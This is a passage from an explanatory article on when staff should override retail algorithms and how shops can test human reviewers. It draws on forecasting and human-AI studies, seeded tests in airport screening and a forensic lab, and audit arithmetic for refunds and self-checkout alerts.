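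The call workers who screen child-abuse reports in Allegheny County, whose overrides Green cites as an exception, had a better record. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined how they responded when a fault fed wrong inputs, often zeros, into some of their risk scores, which run from 1 to 20. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

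The workers had heard the call and could open the family's records, so a score based on missing data sometimes conflicted with what they had heard or read. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, though. The study also measures the workers' decisions against the correctly calculated score, so it doesn't establish that those decisions made children safer.

### When people and AI do better together

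*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone.

The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In one study they describe, the same set-up produced both results:

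| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Somebody who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones also can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, so their corrections are mostly random.

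These experiments ended in 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 update by the same researchers, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from a small part of the evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone.

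Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the spare-parts experiment, in which merchants supplied a forecast and the algorithm set stock levels. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, by contrast, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, which is also how most shops arrange overrides.

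### Why some departures help and others hurt

Much of the difference comes from whether the person has information the machine lacks. Call workers heard the caller, and store managers knew how much work a delivery would create. People judging hotel reviews had only the review, which the AI also had.

Staff also need to find out how their decisions turned out. A store manager who orders too many loaves sees them go stale. A recruiter who turns down a green applicant never learns how long that applicant would have stayed, and a judge never learns what a detained defendant would have done. An attendant who pays a false refund claim usually hears nothing more about it, and so may learn less in ten years of handling refunds than the store manager does in a few months of ordering bread.

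Even people with good information may use it to benefit someone other than the company. The car-parts retailer in the FM magazine article also supplied independent store owners, who were careful with cash and saw the model as a sales ploy. When managers overrode the model, they reduced the stock 7% of the time for company-owned stores but 37% of the time for independent stores, where they often left out products that would probably have sold. A supermarket attendant also has a reason to pay a refund, since refusing it leads to an argument and paying it costs the attendant nothing.

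A recommendation can change these incentives. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases where judges received a recommendation with cases where they did not. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright's explanation is that recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions. Similarly, an attendant may find it easier to refuse a refund if they can blame the till.

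Finally, people are inconsistent. The weaker judges in Angelova and colleagues' study detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. An attendant who has just been cheated may likewise turn away the next honest customer. Inconsistency probably also explains why the rule based on supermarket managers' orders did better than the managers, since it used their knowledge without their day-to-day variation.

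### Letting people make small changes

If a retailer bans overrides because they so often do harm, staff may stop using the system altogether. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called people's distrust of algorithms "algorithm aversion". According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of this research, people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes tend to ignore it, even when they have clear evidence that it is more accurate than a person. For example, a manager may remember the week when the system ordered 200 ice creams for a rainstorm and forget the 50 weeks when its orders were right.

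However, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. This may be compatible with the findings on aversion, because aversion typically follows an error people have seen, and somebody new to a system hasn't seen one yet. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that most studies of aversion involve predictions about the future. Even the best model must sometimes get these wrong, and a store manager sees such errors every week.

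People are more willing to use an algorithm when they have some control over the result, and they will knowingly give up some accuracy for that control. Sele and Chugunova found a similar preference for a model that people could adjust.

Allowing small adjustments can make sense despite the evidence that they do harm, because a small change does only a small amount of harm. If a manager may change an order of 140 loaves by up to 10%, the change can add an error of at most 14 loaves. The shop should accept that risk if the manager would otherwise ignore the system and order 200. Where managers already follow the system without complaint, the shop gains nothing by inviting them to adjust its orders.

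### Rules for a shop

Staff should have the most freedom where they can see something the system can't detect. An attendant who sees that a tin is dented or that milk has gone sour should be able to override the till without entering proof. Where staff have only the information on the screen, they shouldn't be able to change the result without adding a new fact.

For orders, the forecasting evidence supports different rules for different changes:

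| Change to an order | Rule |
|---|---|
| New product, with little sales history | Managers decide, within a spending limit |
| Established product, downward | Managers decide |
| Established product, upward | Managers must name an event, such as a street party |
| Cheap, slow-selling product | No changes |
| Delivery day | Managers decide, if the system ignores handling work |

A retailer should check these rules against its own records, because its managers may be better at raising forecasts than those Fildes and colleagues studied. Some restraint is probably wise. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, a survey of 149 forecasters, concluded that many organisations would forecast better if they followed basic principles such as limiting adjustments.

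The machine needs limits as well. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention a textbook that unsupervised pricing software listed at $23 million. They also mention thousands of products that software priced at £0.01, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Any staff member should be able to stop a price like that, whatever their normal limit. The retailer can also have the system hold any price far outside the usual range until someone reviews it.

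For every departure, the system should record what it recommended, what the person did instead, the fact they gave as a reason, and how things turned out. It should also record the recommendations that staff accepted and how those turned out, so that the two groups can be compared. The judges' results are a reason to keep these records for each person. A chain might eventually give more freedom to managers whose changes have proved useful, but it shouldn't assume that these are the most senior managers.

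### Setting a refund limit

Suppose a customer wants a refund without a receipt and the till recommends refusing. The shop lets attendants pay anyway up to a limit and sends larger refunds to a supervisor, who can look up past refunds and watch the video. Each check costs the shop €4, made up of €1.60 for four minutes of the supervisor's time at €24 an hour and €2.40 in goodwill lost because the customer has to wait.

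What the shop gains from a check depends on how often the attendant would have paid wrongly and the supervisor stops it. If that share is q and the refund is worth V, the check is worthwhile when

qV > €4

The shop might have these figures for a month (all of them assumed):

| Refund | Requests | Average value | Wrong refunds that a supervisor would stop | Loss prevented per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
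| Under €20 | 600 | €10 | 2% | €0.20 |
| €20 to €50 | 250 | €35 | 4% | €1.40 |
| €50 to €100 | 100 | €75 | 6% | €4.50 |
| Over €100 | 50 | €200 | 8% | €16.00 |

Checks pay for themselves on refunds above €50. With the limit there, the supervisor makes 150 checks a month, which cost €600 and prevent €1,250 of losses, so the shop gains €650. A limit of €100 would gain it €600, so the exact figure matters little. Checking every refund would cost €4,000 and prevent only €1,720 of losses.

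If supervisors have only the attendant's evidence and the shares in the table fall by half, a check on a €75 refund prevents only €2.25 in losses, and the limit should rise to €100.

Dishonest customers may learn where the limit is. Somebody with €90 of stolen goods can ask for two €45 refunds, so the limit should apply to each customer's total where the shop can identify the customer. Staff can also exploit the limit by paying refunds to friends, so each attendant needs a daily total too. If the share of wrong refunds between €20 and €50 rose from 4% to 12%, a check on refunds in that range would prevent an average loss of €4.20 and would only just be worth making.

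To notice such a shift, the supervisor could also check a random one in 20 of the refunds below the limit, which would take about 43 checks a month and cost about €170. At the rates in the table, these checks would uncover only about one wrong refund a month. That is too few for a single shop to spot a change quickly, so a chain should pool the results from all its stores.

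## Testing whether the review works

A shop can find out whether its attendants were right to pay small refunds by having a supervisor recheck a random sample of them. Ordinary till records show only that the attendants paid, so an approval rate calculated from those records is a very poor measure of how well they check.

Suppose two shops each get 1,000 flags for unscanned goods in a month. In both, attendants clear 980 of the flags without finding anything, an approval rate of 98%.

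| | Careful shop | Careless shop |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with an unscanned item | 20 | 200 |
| False alarms | 980 | 800 |
| Customers cleared | 980 | 980 |
| Unscanned items found | 20 | 20 |
| Unscanned items missed | 0 | 180 |

The careful shop has a poor detector and excellent staff, while the careless shop has a detector ten times as precise but staff who miss nine faults in ten. Telling them apart requires knowing the right answer in at least some cases. A shop can plant cases with known answers, or establish the right answer afterwards with a more thorough check.

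### Planting cases with known answers

A seeded case has a known right answer and is placed among real cases to test the reviewer. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way, using a technique called threat image projection. The X-ray system occasionally adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it.

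Threat image projection tests screeners and also gives them more threats to find. Real bombs are so rare that most screeners would never see a bomb on screen without it, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely find.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined whether the scores measure anything useful, using 1.2 million results from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. With about 100 projections per screener, roughly 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners, and the rest from luck. That is enough to compare groups, but an airport should want at least 80% before sending one person for compulsory retraining. Reaching 80% took 214 projections per screener on average.

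The number needed rose over the four years because screeners' scores rose. Once most screeners find nine projections in ten, the test can hardly distinguish one screener from another. Buser and colleagues suggest replacing the easiest pictures when the average score approaches 90%. They couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had just seen the same pictures too often.

The airport also hired people to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The odds that a screener caught one rose by nearly half for each standard deviation in the screener's projection score. But screeners caught only 79% of these items, a smaller share than they caught of the projections, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would find 90% of real bombs.

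The scores also leave out false alarms, so a screener who stopped every bag would get a perfect score. A shop should plant harmless cases along with faulty ones. To test a manager who checks face matches, for example, it could mix pairs of pictures that show the same person with pairs that show two lookalikes.

At a till, a colleague from another branch can pose as a customer with an unscanned jar in the bag. If attendants find 60 of 100 such jars, their catch rate is 60%, give or take about 10 percentage points. The margin comes from the usual formula:

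1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.096

With 25 tests, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points. Even with 100 tests each, an attendant who finds 60 jars and one who finds 70 may be equally good, because the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points. A single shop will rarely have enough tests to rank its staff, but it can pool their results to judge the review as a whole.

Wrong answers to test cases must not harm anybody. If a manager confirms a planted face match, the device should reveal the test at once, before staff go looking for a shopper.

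Planting faults also makes faults more common. The airport projected threats onto 2.9% of bags, surely far more than carry real ones. Where real faults are very rare, an organisation that plants many will probably overestimate how well its staff catch the real ones, although the extra practice may keep them alert.

### When reviewers recognise the tests

Some projected threats look unrealistic. A bomb may lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray or appear to pass through the heel of a shoe. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a representative sample of images and judged that 24% had such defects.

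In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, measured how much the defects helped by having 83 other screeners search 600 of the pictures. Odd angles, which affected about one picture in six, made threats easier to find. The researchers estimated that without them the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Easy bags distorted the scores much more. When the researchers left out projections onto nearly empty bags and trays, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. A real smuggler would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so tests should use cluttered bags too.

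Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who meet only projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it added nothing. An attendant who has only found planted jars might likewise relax on learning that a customer isn't a tester. Airports counter this with covert tests that use real objects. These tests also check the hand search that follows the X-ray.

A crime laboratory in Houston disguised its tests more thoroughly. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the laboratory's quality staff invented names and addresses, obtained real police case numbers and sent the evidence through the police property room. By 2018, the staff aimed for seeded cases to equal 5% of each section's completed work.

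Analysts recognized 51 of the 901 completed tests as tests. Some noticed that the handwriting was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. One fingerprint analyst suspected a crowbar because the prints were where nobody would normally hold it. A firearms examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly called it a test, although she had never examined that gun. The laboratory gave a coffee-shop gift card for each correct guess and charged $1 for each wrong one. Analysts had to explain what gave the test away, which helped the quality staff improve later tests.

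The laboratory counted all 901 results as satisfactory, but some of its standards were lenient. A fingerprint case could pass without any prints if the analyst had used the right sequence of techniques. The tests still exposed weaknesses. In one drugs case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box that asked for a fingerprint examination, and the laboratory added a third check. The testers also made mistakes. They contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. A shop should therefore check its own answer before telling an attendant they were wrong.

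An organisation that tests itself may also get results that are too favourable. In 2015 the US Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport screening, decided that the pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes were unreliable and probably too high. It hired a contractor to run independent tests, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office. Similarly, a store manager whose bonus depends on the catch rate shouldn't decide how well the test items are hidden.

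### Checking a sample of approvals again

Seeded cases show how reviewers handle faults that a tester thought of. To find out what reviewers miss in real cases, an organization can pick approvals at random and have a second reviewer decide them again without seeing the first decision.

Suppose a supervisor fully rescans the baskets of 100 customers whom attendants have just cleared. In the careless shop, about 18 baskets will contain an unscanned item, because 180 of the 980 cleared customers had one, while in the careful shop none will. The supervisor should choose the baskets only after the attendant has finished, so that the attendant can't take more care with those customers.

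A second reviewer who works from video will miss some faults. If the reviewer catches half the faults in seeded cases, finding nine faults in 100 approvals suggests a true figure of about 18. The true figure may be higher, since the attendant is likely to have missed items that are hard to see on video too.

Seeing the first reviewer's answer may influence the second reviewer. At the Houston laboratory, a second firearms examiner normally sees the first examiner's notes. Hundl and colleagues report that when the laboratory hid the notes in 40 cases, the two examiners disagreed in eight and settled every disagreement by discussion. Those disagreements don't establish a 20% error rate, because two careful people can read a worn bullet differently. But an examiner who had read the notes first might never have raised some of them.

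Wrongly confirming a face match harms somebody, so a shop should recheck every match that led staff to approach a shopper. This needn't take long, since each store in the New Zealand trial acted on about five matches a month.

### Checking cases that raised no flag

Neither method shows what the machine failed to flag. For that, a shop has to take unflagged baskets at random and rescan every item.

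If staff rescan 300 baskets and find nothing wrong, the share of faulty baskets is probably below 1%. If the share were exactly 1%, the chance of finding no faults in 300 baskets would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. When a sample contains no faults, the highest fault rate still plausible at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the sample size.

Even a rate below 1% can mean many missed items, because most transactions raise no flag. The bagging scale in the earlier example left 9,360 of 10,000 transactions unflagged. If 1% of those were faulty, customers would leave with about 94 unscanned items, compared with the 150 that the scale flagged. The scale could therefore miss more than a third of all unscanned items and still be consistent with a clean audit. In that example it missed 50, and an audit of 300 baskets would have found none of them about one time in five.

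Doing more audits reduces the effect of chance on the results, but it doesn't correct for checks that miss errors. In the 2018 study of handheld scanners by ECR Retail Loss, staff who rescanned only a few items found far fewer errors than staff who rescanned everything. ECR Retail Loss' *Self Checkouts* describes a later meeting where Asda, IKEA, Metro and Waitrose gave updates on their own audits. Partial checks found errors in 2% to 3% of baskets, while full checks found them in 25% to 50%.

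Most of the 60 or more retailers at that meeting still had little interest in changing their procedures. Adrian Beck told Peacock, in *Embracing the Evolution of Scan and Go*, that some retailers avoid random full audits because the audits inconvenience customers. Others offer vouchers to the shoppers they check. Audits can be rare enough to affect few customers. One retailer in the 2018 study fully checks only one in 5,000 of its handheld-scanner customers. At that rate, a chain would need 1.5 million customers to collect 300 audits, so it would have to combine audits from several stores or collect them over a longer period.

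A retailer comparing stores should allow for basket size. In the 2018 study's full audits, staff found an error in 26% of baskets with fewer than 15 items and in 68% of those with 57 or more, so a store that serves families will look worse than a city-centre branch even if its shoppers are just as careful. The audit should also count items that customers scanned twice. Double scans made up 23% of item errors at three companies with usable figures, and an audit that counts only lost sales would leave those customers overcharged.

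### Decision times and breakdowns

Decision times in the till records prove little by themselves, but once a shop has some test results, it can compare how long attendants spent on the planted jars they found with how long they spent on those they missed. If they spent less time on the ones they missed, haste is a likely cause. If the times are similar, they may be looking in the wrong place or without much attention, like the circuit-board inspectors who spent as long as others but found fewer faults.

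Some tills also let attendants cancel an alert remotely, from a monitoring station. One retailer told ECR Retail Loss that it could count remote cancellations to see which stores were above average. For a weight alert, a remote cancellation is better evidence than the time taken, because an attendant who never walked over can't have looked in the bag.

Organisations should also break down results by type of alert, reviewer and time. Ray and colleagues argue that similar approval rates for every type of alert can be a sign of alert fatigue. Time on duty may matter as much as the hour of day. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, cites a study of projection results in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied usually changed position about every 20 minutes.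 A shop could also rotate its attendants if they miss more jars late in a long spell at the tills.

A manager who breaks the data down too far will have too few flags in each group to compare. Five types of alert, eight attendants and 12 opening hours make 480 combinations, so 1,000 flags would leave about two in each. The manager should look at one breakdown at a time and combine several months. Even then, if a shop compares 20 equally good attendants, about one will fall outside the 95% margin by chance. Figures also vary with shifts, because an attendant who works on Friday evenings will see more wine and more queues than one who works on Tuesday mornings. An unusual figure is therefore a reason to run more tests rather than send a warning letter.

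### Why ordinary records mislead

In the careless shop's records, every cleared flag looks like a false alarm, so the detector's precision appears to be 2%, the same as in the careful shop, when it is actually 20%. A manager who trusts these records will complain to the supplier about the detector and leave the review unchanged.

The shop learns the outcome of only some decisions. If an attendant finds an unscanned jar, the shop knows the flag was right, but if the attendant clears the sale, the customer leaves and nobody finds out what was in the bag. With face matches, the shop can also miss errors when staff act on the match. If they eject the wrong shopper and the shopper doesn't complain, the shop records a correct match.

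These gaps do more damage if the supplier uses reviewers' clicks to retrain the detector. In the careless shop, 180 of the 200 real faults would be labelled "nothing wrong", so the detector would learn not to flag customers who do the same thing. The next month, it might raise fewer flags, and attendants might find something in a larger share of them. Both changes would look like progress, although more goods were leaving the shop without a flag. If attendants clear every flag at the Friday peak because of the queue, a detector that uses the time could also learn to treat Friday's shoppers as honest.

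The supplier should train the detector on independently verified answers, such as those from full rescans, second reviews and investigated complaints. It should leave seeded cases out of the training data, or the detector may learn to recognise the testers. When a new version would stop raising some flags, the shop can still send a random one in 20 of them to attendants and fully rescan those baskets to check whether the new version has learned to ignore real faults.

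### Using overrides to repair the system

Once a shop knows which flags were wrong, it can group them by cause and start with the most common cause. One British grocer gave ECR Retail Loss a list of 486,000 items that audits had found unscanned. Twenty-bottle packs of Budweiser accounted for the largest share of their value. The retailer thought that the packs carried more than one barcode and that customers were scanning the wrong one. Changing the packaging could prevent this mistake, whereas more alerts about beer would send attendants to correct it repeatedly.

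Grouping by product has limits. The grocer's list covered 52,000 products, and the 20 that customers most often failed to scan made up only 6% of the items. But 17 of those 20 were fruit, vegetables or dairy, so a better menu for loose produce might help more than fixing the 20 products separately. Beck and Peacock discussed compiling a shared list of troublesome products that retailers could take to manufacturers.

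A shop should also retire flags that never change an outcome, but it needs more checks first when a miss would cost more. With the earlier figures, a visit for a missed scan worth €2.50 pays only if at least 35% of such flags are right. If seven full rescans in a row find nothing, the true share is probably lower, because at 35% the chance of such a run is only about 5% (0.65⁷). For a suspected walkaway worth €88, the cut-off is 1.4%, and the shop would need about 215 checks in a row that find nothing. Routine clearances don't count towards either number, and the shop should keep flags required by law whatever the result.

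After each repair to the review, the shop should run the seeded tests again. Removing useless flags ought to make attendants check the rest more carefully, but the shop has to measure the catch rate to know whether it does.

Finding the most common causes requires counting them, but ECR Retail Loss found in 2022 that retailers had no consistent set of measures for self-checkout, which it attributed partly to low priority. It recommended recording how often each type of alert occurs and how long customers wait for an attendant. It also suggested tracking queues, barcodes that won't scan, abandoned sales, machine faults and abuse of staff.

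### A monthly review

A store manager could run the following review. The sample sizes and triggers are starting points that each shop should adjust to its own losses.

| What to look at | Sample | Result that calls for a change | Change to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded faults | 25 a month, in batches of 100 | Catch rate falls by 15 points | Find out whether staffing, flags or the screen changed |
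| Baskets that attendants cleared | 50 full rescans a month | Five or more contain a fault | Give attendants more time or better evidence |
| Baskets with no flag | 100 full rescans a month, over three months | Six or more in 300 contain a fault | Lower the threshold or repair the detector |
| Wait for an attendant, by hour | Every alert | Average above two minutes | Move staff to that hour or raise the threshold |
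| Causes of false alarms | Every alert with a recorded cause | One cause accounts for a fifth | Fix it and repeat the seeded tests |
| Each type of flag | Full rescans | Enough clean checks in a row | Retire the flag |
| Each attendant and hour | Three months of results | One stands out twice running | Test more, then retrain or shorten spells at the tills |
| Value of the review | Estimates from the rows above | Negative for three months after repairs | End the human step |

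The 15-point trigger for seeded faults is just outside the margin of error for comparing two batches of 100. If each rescan takes two minutes and each planted case takes ten, the tests take about nine hours a month and cost about €165 in wages at €18 an hour. That may be too much for a small shop, but a chain can spread the tests over several stores.

If a shop ends the human step, it can let the machine decide, provided the machine is accurate enough by itself. Otherwise, the shop should switch the machine off. A retailer whose managers can't reliably spot wrong face matches shouldn't let the software ban people unaided. The law requires supervision for age checks, so a shop that gets a bad test result there should improve training or add staff.

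The last row of the table gives opposite answers for the careful and careless shops. Suppose each unscanned item is worth €10, a visit costs €0.225 in wages, and stopping an honest customer costs €1 in goodwill:

| Monthly value of the review | Careful shop | Careless shop now | Careless shop if staff caught 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses prevented | €200 | €200 | €1,200 |
| Wages | €225 | €225 | €225 |
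| Goodwill lost | €980 | €800 | €800 |
| Gain or loss | −€1,005 | −€825 | +€175 |

The careless shop should keep the review and fix it, because the review would cover its cost if attendants caught just over half of the faults. The careful shop's attendants already catch every fault, so more training can't make their visits worth the cost. That shop should stop sending attendants to these flags unless it can get a better detector or the visits deter a lot of theft.
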